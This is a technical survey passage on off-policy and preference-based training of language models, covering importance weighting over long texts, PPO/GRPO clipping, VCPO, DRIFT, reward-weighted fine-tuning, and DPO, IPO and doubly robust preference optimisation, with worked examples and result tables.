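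Yuan's simulated outcomes were not late, incomplete or biased towards certain kinds of error, as real feedback may be. The successes-only method had a single training run in every comparison, as did full-label training on emotions and with the larger model. Yuan did not test POEM, BanditNet or a doubly robust method, so the finding that weights add nothing applies only to weighting the squared error on these logs. A method designed around the weights might do better.

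## When the action is a whole text

An importance weight corrects for how often the logging policy chose an action. When the action is a response of T tokens, the weight is a product with one factor per token:

w(x, y) = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T, where wₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If the trained model gives each of 500 tokens 2% more probability than the logging policy did, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If it gives each token 2% less, the weight is about 0.00004.

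In most responses some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. Suppose each ratio is independently 1.02 or 0.98 with equal chance. The mean square of the weight is then 1.22, and 1,000 logged responses are worth about 820 fresh ones. With ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the mean square is 145, and the same log is worth about 7 fresh responses. A typical response then has a weight of 0.08, while about one in a thousand has a weight above 80. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, even a million logged responses would be worth less than one fresh response. Weighting whole responses therefore works only while the two models are nearly identical.

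### Token-level weights and clipping

Most reinforcement learning for language models avoids the product. Training follows the gradient of the policy's value, which is the average over logged responses of

w(x, y) A(x, y) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline. Two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), replace w in each term of the sum with that token's own ratio, wₜ.

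The token's ratio corrects for the chance of choosing that token given the text before it, but not for the chance that the new policy would have written the earlier text or continued in the same way. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The logging policy gets each one right half the time, and the new policy 80% of the time. A quarter of the logged responses succeed, and each has a full weight of 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, which gives 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, the new policy's true value. With token-level weights, each token of a successful response is weighted by only 1.6, which gives 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40. In a long text, the missing factor is the product of hundreds of other tokens' ratios, and it differs from one response to the next.

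A compromise is to multiply only the ratios up to and including the current token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes this to keep the correction for the earlier text without the variance from later tokens. The correction is exact only if the advantage reflects how the new policy would finish the response, which a single reward for the old policy's ending does not quite do.

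PPO and GRPO also clip. Each token contributes

min( wₜ A, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip moves a ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response stops affecting the gradient once it has become 20% more likely than when the old model sampled it. A token in a bad response stops once it has become 20% less likely. This keeps updates small, but it discards the signal from tokens on which the policies already differ most.

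Other methods limit the weight. Truncation caps it, as clipping does in off-policy evaluation. Masking drops any token or response whose weight is too large. The GSPO algorithm uses the geometric mean of a response's ratios, which is very stable because it corrects very little. In the example where the true weight is 20,000, the geometric mean would be 1.02.

### Two methods that manage the weights

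Training is faster if some processors generate responses while others update the model. The responses then come from a slightly older version of the model, so the logging policy is known and close to the current one. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used whole-response weights capped at 8 in this setting and studied why training sometimes collapsed. The effective sample size fell first. A few responses then dominated the updates, the model moved sharply away from the version generating the responses, and its accuracy dropped.

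Their remedy, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), has two parts. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size as a share of the batch, relative to the same share with fresh samples. It also subtracts the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient,

b = Σᵢ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. Responses that would move the model most therefore count most in the baseline.

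The table compares VCPO with ordinary training that waits for fresh responses, both on a 7-billion-parameter model. VCPO's responses were up to ten updates old on the first two tasks and up to two updates old on the third.

| | Untrained | Fresh responses | Older responses, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.6% | 38.4%, 143 GPU-hours | 41.9%, 90 GPU-hours |
| MATH-500 | 40.2% | 72.0%, 134 GPU-hours | 71.6%, 93 GPU-hours |
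| AIME 2025, with tools | 5.3% | 26.7%, 420 GPU-hours | 27.8%, 169 GPU-hours |

VCPO saved time at about the same accuracy, and it stayed stable with responses up to 128 updates old. The experiments were fairly small, using four to eight GPUs.

Huang and colleagues also tested simpler remedies, which did worse. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and responses up to 12 updates old, they tried truncating and masking weights computed per token, per response and as geometric means. Truncating the weights of whole responses at 8 delayed collapse the longest but did not reliably prevent it. Masking whole responses sometimes discarded nearly all of them. Adding a small KL penalty did not prevent collapse either, and it lowered the best accuracy. Their hardware enlarges the mismatch between the two copies of the model, so collapse may come later on other hardware.

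*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces selective importance sampling, which weights each token separately using a test from rejection sampling. Let wₜ be the ratio of the new model's probability for the logged token to the old model's, and let M be the largest such ratio for any possible next token. The method accepts the logged token with probability wₜ/M. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their weight wₜ. To save computation, the method searches for M only among the old model's most probable tokens.

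Accepted tokens do follow the new model's distribution, but the change alters the average gradient, contrary to what Li and colleagues conclude. Suppose the old model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the new model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so M is 1.6. The method always accepts the first token and gives it a weight of 1 instead of 1.6. It accepts the second a quarter of the time, for an average weight of 0.55 instead of 0.4. The method pulls every weight towards 1, which adds bias and reduces variance, as clipping does.

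It still seems to help. Across three algorithms and two models, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.1 to 6.4 points, and the gain on search tasks was 0.6 to 3.1 points. The smallest mathematics gain, from 52.4 to 53.5 with GSPO, came from the best of three settings for how many tokens the search for M covers. The other two settings scored 52.3 and 52.5, about the same as GSPO alone.

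A comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model suggests that how a method limits the weights matters more than whether it uses them. Setting every weight to 1, which removes the correction, gave an average of 47.3. Unclipped token weights gave 48.1, and GRPO's usual clipping gave 49.1. A method that caps the weights but keeps every token's gradient reached 54.4, and selective importance sampling combined with a looser form of clipping reached 54.2 to 55.1.

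Both methods rely on new responses from a recent version of the model. With a fixed log, the trained model keeps moving away from the logging policy and the effective sample size does not recover.

### When the propensities are unknown

Computing the weights also requires propensities, which many datasets omit. A developer who still has the old model can recompute them, but only by reproducing the sampling settings, such as temperature. A temperature of 0.7 turns token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.64 and 0.36. If the developer overlooks this, and the more likely token was sampled at each of 500 such choices, the propensity is wrong by a factor of about 10¹⁴. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens give some responses a propensity of zero.

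Huang and colleagues note that even with correct settings, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities for the same text because of numerical precision, hardware or implementation. An error of 1% per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight of a 500-token response by a factor of about 145.

Many datasets also combine responses from several models. The propensity of a response is then the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by how often each model answered, so computing it requires every model and its share of the traffic. If the provider has withdrawn a model without saving its probabilities, nobody can compute them exactly. In the training system that Huang and colleagues used, a single response could span several versions of the model, because the parameters changed while the response was being generated.

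### What happens to the added constant

Implicit exploration, which adds a constant γ to every propensity, seems a natural remedy because no weight can then exceed 1/γ. In the running example, with 1,000 records, γ was 0.066 and the propensities were 0.9 and 0.1, so both numbers mattered. But if each token of a 500-token response has a probability of about 0.368, the whole response has a probability near 10⁻²¹⁷. Adding 0.066 to that gives 0.066. The objective becomes

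(1/n) Σᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) rᵢ / (pᵢ + γ) ≈ (1/γ) × (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The factor 1/γ is the same for every policy, so the method maximises the unweighted sum of reward times π(y | x), and the propensities no longer have any effect.

The regret guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. It includes the term 2γC_γ(π′), in which each reward is multiplied by γ/(μ + γ). That fraction is now almost exactly 1, so the term is about 2V(π′), yet no policy's regret can exceed V(π′) when rewards are non-negative. A much smaller γ would not help. It would have to be about 10⁻²¹⁷ for a propensity of that size to affect the fraction noticeably, and the cap on the weights would then be about 10²¹⁷.

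Averaged over many logs, the unweighted objective equals

E[ Σ_y μ(y | x) π(y | x) r(x, y) ],

which favours responses that the old policy wrote often. In the running example, A scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B scores 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The best policy under this objective always picks A, the worse action, and more records make no difference.

### Translation systems that show one answer

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, used the same unweighted objective for a different reason. Commercial translation systems avoid risk by showing users only the most probable translation. Its propensity is 1 and that of every other translation is 0, so there is nothing for weights to correct. They called the objective deterministic propensity matching:

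(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

With positive rewards, propensity overfitting occurs here too: a flexible policy gives every logged translation a probability of 1, however bad it is. Lawrence and colleagues therefore used a form of self-normalisation, dividing by the total probability of the logged translations:

Σᵢ rᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Raising the probability of a poor translation now lowers the score. But in a follow-up, *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved that the new objective also has a degenerate solution. If three logged translations have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, a policy reaches the maximum score of 0.9 by giving the first any probability above zero and the other two none. The policy then never produces the second translation, even though it is good, and the objective does not control where the freed probability goes,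 so it could go to translations worse than the logged ones.

The remedy is to add a reward model r̂, as in doubly robust estimation. With π̄ᵢ for the logged translation's probability divided by the average over the log, the objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ (rᵢ − c r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)) π̄ᵢ + c Σ_y r̂(xᵢ, y) π(y | xᵢ) ].

The last sum covers translations that never appeared in the log, so freed probability moves towards those with high predicted rewards. Setting c = 1 resembles the usual doubly robust estimator, while c = Cov(r, r̂) / Var(r̂) minimises the variance. The division and the subtraction are both control variates, which are corrections that use a related quantity to reduce an estimate's variance.

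Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives by adapting general translation systems to transcribed talks and to news. They simulated user ratings by comparing each logged translation with a human translation. The table gives test scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Talks, German to English | News, French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
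| Divided by total probability | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| With reward model, c = 1 | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| With reward model, best c | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| Tuned on human translations | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The best method closed about 70% of the gap to a system tuned on human translations on the talks, and about 40% on the news. Randomised logging hardly improved on this, raising the best gain on the talks only from 2.02 to 2.09 points. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that much of the exploration comes from the variety of the sentences. The system translates the same phrase differently in different sentences, so the log contains alternatives for the phrase even though it holds only one translation per sentence. This requires a model that applies what it learns about a phrase in one sentence to other sentences.

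Lawrence and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by checking against human translations of a separate set of sentences, so their results do not show that a log alone is enough. Their offline estimates of a system's quality, made from 10,000 randomly sampled translations, would have been a poor substitute for this check. The estimates' average errors ranged from 1 to 8 BLEU points, depending on the estimator and dataset, while the largest gain from learning was about 2 points.

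The systems were also linear models that computed probabilities over at most 1,000 candidate translations, so these were not vanishingly small. The follow-up left the extension to neural translation open, because dividing by a total over the whole log requires too much memory. A year later, BanditNet solved this problem for image classifiers by replacing the division with a constant baseline. Long texts still pose another problem, because the gradient of π(y | x) is π(y | x) times the gradient of its logarithm, so a response with a probability of 10⁻²¹⁷ has almost no influence on training.

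Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, argues that this kind of difficulty is general. With many actions, the main obstacle is optimising the objective, and better estimates of a policy's value do not remove it. Objectives based on log π(y | x) are easier to optimise, and training with them works better than training with more sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions. Recent methods for learning from logged text have also switched to such objectives.

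### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every recorded response. Reward-weighted fine-tuning multiplies each response's log-probability by its reward. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, derive it from the importance-weighted value. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. With u = π/μ and non-negative rewards,

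V(π) = E_μ[ r π/μ ] ≥ E_μ[ r (1 + log π − log μ) ] = E_μ[ r log π ] + C,

where E_μ averages over logged responses and C does not depend on π. The logarithm turns the propensity into a separate term that training can ignore. It also turns the product over tokens into a sum, so existing fine-tuning software needs only one extra number per response.

The two sides are equal when π = μ, so any policy that raises the lower bound above its starting value is better than the logging policy. But the bound loosens as π moves away from μ, and the improvement may be small. In the running example, the bound is highest when the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to μ times that action's mean reward. This gives A a probability of 87%, the same as imitating the successful records.

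Adding a constant to every reward also changes the result. Adding 1 raises the probability of A to 89%, closer to the logging policy's 90%. Subtracting the average reward instead gives A a negative weight and B a positive one, so training moves towards B, the better action. However, the lower bound no longer holds with negative rewards, and the objective rises without limit as the probability of A approaches zero.

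Mukherjee and colleagues tried both versions on conversations in which a model had three turns to answer a question. They took 500 tasks from each of six datasets and logged three conversations per task. GPT-4o gave each conversation an overall score, which served as the reward. One version used the raw score, while the other, SWiFt, subtracted the task's mean score from it and divided by the standard deviation. All the methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same logs.

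SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. On the ARC science questions, when the model reasoned before answering, SWiFt scored 79.9%, compared with 78.9% for the plain version, 69.9% for fine-tuning on only the best conversations, 64.7% for DPO and 37.7% for the untrained model. The comparisons did not include PPO, GRPO or any other method that uses importance weights. The three conversations for each task came from different temperatures, so the log mixed three policies, and SWiFt did not require their propensities.

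Training did not always raise the reward. On CoSQL, a dataset of database questions, SWiFt raised accuracy from the untrained model's 20% to 65%, but the average reward fell from 5.65 to 4.87. Reward also fell slightly on two other datasets. Training may have taught the model to state its final answer in the form the accuracy check required, which would explain how accuracy could rise so much while the judge's scores fell.

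Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, obtain different weights from the KL-penalised objective. Standard reinforcement learning approaches that objective's best policy, π*, by minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which requires new samples from π at every update. DRIFT reverses the two and minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which requires samples from π*. Those can come from a fixed log, because the importance weight from the reference model to π* is

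π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) for that prompt. The length of the text has dropped out, because the weight depends only on the reward. If the log holds K responses to a prompt and Z is their average, no weight can exceed K.

The two directions of the KL divergence have the same solution only if the model can represent π* exactly. The method also needs rewards without noise. In the running example with β = 0.1, training on the true success rates gives B a probability of 45%. Training on each record's outcome, 0 or 1, gives B only 13%, because the exponential weights a success about 22,000 times as much as a failure, so the method goes back to imitating successes. Mu and colleagues restrict DRIFT to tasks where a program can check the answer, which avoids this problem, but it would arise with user ratings.

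The models trained on mathematics problems, with up to five attempts at each problem and a fixed message after each wrong attempt. Training used only the last attempt, because the earlier ones were known to be wrong. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8 | 32.3 |
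| Ordinary fine-tuning, five turns | 46.7 | 36.2 |
| DRIFT | 49.5 | 41.2 |
| UFO, reinforcement learning with new samples | 48.5 | 39.9 |

On three general benchmarks, UFO scored slightly higher with both models. Those benchmarks include multiple-choice questions, where a model can succeed by eliminating wrong options over several attempts. Mu and colleagues point out that DRIFT can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in the log.

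### Choosing a prompt instead of writing the text

Another way to avoid the problem is to give the policy fewer actions to choose from. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, the policy chooses one of a fixed set of prompts for each user, and a frozen language model writes the text. The propensity is then the probability of choosing that prompt, however long the text is. Developers can use this approach with a model they can access only through a paid service, and it leaves the model's safety training unchanged.

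With 1,000 prompts, the weights can still be large. If the logging policy picks uniformly, a policy that always chooses one prompt has a weight of 1,000 on the few records that match. The method reduces this by using the text that each prompt produced. It represents sentences as points in an embedding space, where similar sentences lie close together, and replaces the ordinary weight with

(chance that π leads to a sentence like the logged one) / (chance that μ does).

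Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts lead to much the same film description. The logging policy produces such a description 5% of the time, so the weight is at most 20. One record of such a description also provides evidence about all 50 prompts. The log doesn't contain the description's probability under μ, but the developer can estimate it by rerunning the old prompt policy and the frozen model.

The choice of how close two sentences must be to count as similar trades bias against variance. A wide neighbourhood reduces variance by keeping the weights small, but it can add bias by treating sentences as interchangeable when users may not. For example, two descriptions that differ by one false statement could lie very close together.

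In a simulation with 1,000 actions, the method did better with 500 records than competing methods did with 8,000. The competing methods included plain weighting, a reward model and doubly robust learning. A larger test used Mistral-7B to write film descriptions, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 records. The average improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was about five times that of the other methods. However, the rewards came from a model trained on film ratings, and no users read the descriptions. The method is also limited to what the frozen model already writes in response to the listed prompts.

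## Training on pairs of compared responses

The usual way to learn from preference pairs is to fit a reward model to them and then train a policy on its rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does both in one step. Neither method uses propensities, although some newer methods do.

### From pairs to a policy

Write y_w for the response the rater preferred and y_l for the one the rater rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward function minimises

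−Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs.

In the running example, suppose the logging policy draws both responses in each pair, and A and B have rewards of 0.5 and 0.7. A rater then prefers B to A with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. Of 1,000 pairs, about 180 contain both A and B, and B wins about 99 of these. The best fit puts B's reward above A's by log(99/81) = 0.20. The other 820 pairs compare a response with itself, so they don't affect the fit.

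The second step maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, dividing this objective by β gives

J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y) log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

Now let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* gives

J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof and explicitly treats preference learning as an offline contextual bandit problem.

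Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for long texts. PPO gets around this by sampling responses and adjusting the model gradually. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

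−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

Training minimises this loss directly over π, and β log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward. In the running example with β = 0.1, both methods give B a probability of 45%, the same as the closed-form solution gave when the success rates were known exactly.

A small β magnifies noise in the estimated rewards, because the policy depends on the reward difference divided by β. With 180 informative pairs, the estimated difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.15. An error of that size would move B's probability down to 16% or up to 79%.

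Suppose π_ref gives the preferred response in a pair of longer texts a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115, and after some training the model gives them −118 and −119. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. The model now predicts the rater's choice with probability σ(0.6), or 65%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44. The tiny probabilities are not a problem, because the loss depends only on the changes in their logarithms.

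Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice, here 35%. Rafailov and colleagues call this factor an importance weight. It measures how badly the model predicts the pair and, unlike an importance weight in the bandit sense, contains no propensity. They found that training without this factor could make the model degenerate.

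The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it would also be 0.44 if both had become less likely, at −121 and −122. The probability they lose goes to other responses, and *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a case in which it goes to a terrible response that the starting model never wrote. Suppose π_ref gives two good responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a new policy gives them 0.09 and 0.01 and a terrible third response 0.90. On pairs in which the first response beats the second, the new policy has a lower loss than π_ref because it makes the first nine times as likely as the second, instead of 1.5 times.

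### Why both routes are direct methods

In bandit terms, both routes are forms of the direct method. The two-stage route fits an explicit reward model, and DPO fits an implicit one. Each pair counts once, regardless of how likely the logging policy was to produce it.

If the rewards can match every preference rate, the source of the responses affects how precise the fit is, but not what it converges to. For example, if all 1,000 pairs had compared A with B, B would have won about 550, and the fitted difference would again be 0.20.

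A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards cannot match every preference rate. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the policy whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. The mix of pairs can therefore determine which response ranks highest.

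Their example has three responses with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, and a starting model that picks each equally often. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ until the win rate implied by the policy matches the first response's win rate in the data. This makes the second response, which is the best, the least likely. With β = 10, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97, and adding more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this. If the data held all three pairs equally often, DPO would lower θ and favour the best response.

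Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would also lower θ, because it maximises the average reward of the policy's own responses. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds variables to account for the part of the reward the policy cannot represent. Models trained with AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences better than models trained with DPO.

### Identity preference optimisation

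Another problem arises when the recorded preferences are unanimous. If B beats A in every comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit pushes their reward difference towards infinity. DPO then pushes A's probability to zero, whatever the value of β. A small number of comparisons can easily be unanimous. If raters prefer B 80% of the time, B still has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so every preference they record is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage route is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

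Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the total preference. This is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from μ, the policy that produced the data. IPO maximises this probability minus the KL penalty. Its loss for one pair is

( log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

With β = 0.1, the target for the gap between the two log-ratios is 5. In the pair worked through above, the gap was 2 − (−4) = 6, so IPO would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and one of them always wins. The best policy under IPO then gives the winner a probability of 62% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1, while the best policy under DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

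Total preference is also well defined when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as it must be when preferences are cyclic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO and DPO on an example with four actions. Action 1 beats action 2 in 99% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 75%, 3 beats 1 in 75%, and 4 beats each of the others in 75%. With β = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4 and DPO favoured action 1. They attribute DPO's result to action 1's 99% win rate against action 2.

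The DPO loss alone does not explain that result if every pair appears equally often. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit produces rewards that reproduce each action's average win rate, so it also ranks action 4 first. The difference probably came from the sample of pairs or from the training. When both responses in each pair come from the same source, DPO's implicit rewards and IPO's total preference rank the responses in the same order, but IPO changes how far the policy moves.

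The order of the actions depends on how often each one appears in the data. If action 2 made up 70% of the responses and the others 10% each, action 1 would win 79% of its comparisons on average and action 4 would win 73%. Both methods would then rank action 1 first.

Win rates can also fail to reflect how strongly raters prefer a response. Suppose 70% of raters value A one point above B, and 30% value B four points above A. B's average reward is half a point higher, but if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 52% of comparisons, so both methods favour A. In a simulation with a mixed population, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) found that the DPO policy favoured options near the middle of a scale, while the policy with the highest average reward favoured options near both ends.

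### When other models wrote the responses

Most public preference datasets contain responses from models other than the one a developer wants to train. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses came from several models, including GPT-4. A developer training a smaller model on this dataset cannot look up the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its own responses.

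The data may therefore leave part of the policy undetermined. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, π_ref picks three responses equally often, but the data contain only the first two. Minimizing the IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two but doesn't constrain the third, so the loss is equally low whether the third has a probability of 0, 1/3 or 0.99. The DPO loss doesn't constrain the third response's probability either. If the source and π_ref can produce exactly the same responses, a single policy minimizes the average IPO loss among policies that can also produce those responses.

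The source also affects what DPO learns from the responses in the dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO's best policy reshapes π_ref according to the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If a strong model wrote most of the chosen responses and a weak one most of the rejected ones, training favours whatever distinguishes the strong model's responses from the weak one's, including stylistic habits that raters did not care about.

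The mismatch also undermines the guarantees of pessimistic variants of DPO, such as chi-squared preference optimisation, which penalises large values of π/π_ref more heavily than DPO does. These guarantees assume that π_ref produced the data, or that the developer has another policy close to the one that produced it.

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It splits the pairs into several equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. It then adjusts the policies' probabilities to put their implicit rewards on a common scale, and the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest adjusted value. Policies trained on different pairs tend to disagree where the data are sparse, so taking the lowest value is a form of pessimism.

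The method samples from this policy by rejection. One of the trained policies generates a response, and the method accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest adjusted value divided by that policy's own value. If the lowest value is 0.01 and the policy that generated the response gave it 0.2, the chance of acceptance is 5%. Rejections are more common when the policies' values differ widely, so those prompts take longer to answer. Barla and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of prompts and responses, the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. In tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO improved on DPO. A version that works token by token needs less computation but only approximates the policy in the proof.

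Developers usually take a simpler approach. Some, like Rafailov and colleagues, first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses, which moves π_ref closer to the source of the responses. Others keep the prompts, have the model write its own responses and label them with a reward model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats these choices as settings to tune. It tries six combinations for each algorithm, with or without the extra fine-tuning and with one of three kinds of response pairs: the original responses, the best and worst of six written by the model, or two of those six picked at random.

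Training on another model's responses does not always hurt. When *InCo-DPO* (2025) used DPO to train a lightly tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, responses from a much stronger 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave better results than the Mistral model's own. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had already been extensively instruction-tuned, the models' own responses worked better.

### Doubly robust estimation for pairs

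Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reintroduce propensities in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Like IPO, their method targets the total preference of π over the source of the data, which they take to be the reference policy. They allow for cases where the developer does not know this policy and must estimate it.

Each record holds a prompt, two responses y₁ and y₂ from μ, and z, which is 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. Let ĝ(y, y′) be a model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and let w = π/μ̂, where μ̂ is the estimate of μ. The direct method has π write new responses and uses the model to compare them with the recorded ones:

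p̂_DM = (1/2n) Σᵢ E_{y∼π}[ ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂) ].

The weighted estimator needs no preference model. It adds up the weights of the winning responses:

p̂_IPW = (1/2n) Σᵢ [ w(y₁) z + w(y₂) (1 − z) ].

The doubly robust estimator corrects the direct method wherever the rater's choice differs from the model's prediction:

p̂_DR = p̂_DM + (1/2n) Σᵢ ( w(y₁) − w(y₂) ) ( z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) ).

In the running example, "always B" beats A 55% of the time and ties with B, so its total preference is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. The 1,000 pairs include 99 in which B beats A and about ten that compare B with itself. Each of these pairs adds 5, half of B's weight of 10, to the weighted sum. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives 109 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.545. The table shows the results if the preference model wrongly treats A and B as equally good, or if the developer takes B's propensity to be 0.2 instead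 of 0.1.

| | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Preference model wrong | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Propensity wrong | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.545 |
| Both wrong | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.523 |

As with ratings, the remaining bias is a product of the two errors. Xu and colleagues also prove that if both estimates improve fast enough as the data grow, the estimator's mean squared error approaches the lowest possible for a broad class of estimators.

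Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) trains the policy to maximise p̂_DR minus a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues compare it with PPO and DPO in the case where the Bradley–Terry model is true. Let e_μ be the typical relative error of the estimated propensities, e_r the typical error of the reward model, and v a measure of the complexity of the policy class. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the bounds on regret are

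DRPO: β + √(v/n) + e_μ × e_r,

PPO: β + √(v/n) + e_r,

DPO: exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + e_μ,

where c is a constant. If the Bradley–Terry model is false, a similar bound for DRPO holds for the total preference, with the error of the preference model in place of e_r. The 1/β in the DPO bound reflects the magnified noise seen in the running example.

The product of e_μ and e_r is smaller than e_r only when e_μ is below 1. For example, if e_μ is 0.2 and e_r is 0.3, their product is 0.06. For text, e_μ can easily exceed 1. An estimate that is 1% too high on each of 128 tokens is 3.6 times the true value for the whole response, a relative error of 2.6. The bounds only limit how large the regret can be, so a method with a smaller bound does not necessarily do better. The DPO bound is especially loose for text because it assumes a minimum probability for every possible response and its hidden constants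 grow as that minimum shrinks.

### Tests of double robustness

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on a task with a known answer. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on IMDb film reviews and had it complete reviews from their first five words. A sentiment classifier scored the completions, and simulated raters chose between pairs of them with Bradley–Terry probabilities that favored the more positive one. They used DPO on such pairs to train the policy that the estimator would evaluate. That policy's true total preference over the fine-tuned model was 0.681.

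They then ran 500 simulations with right and wrong versions of two inputs, the preference model and the propensities. The wrong preference model returned random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong propensities came from the model before fine-tuning. When both inputs were right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. The error was much larger when both were wrong, and it hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. It fell substantially when either one was right.

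A repeat with a 7-billion-parameter model gave these mean squared errors:

| Pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Preference model wrong | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
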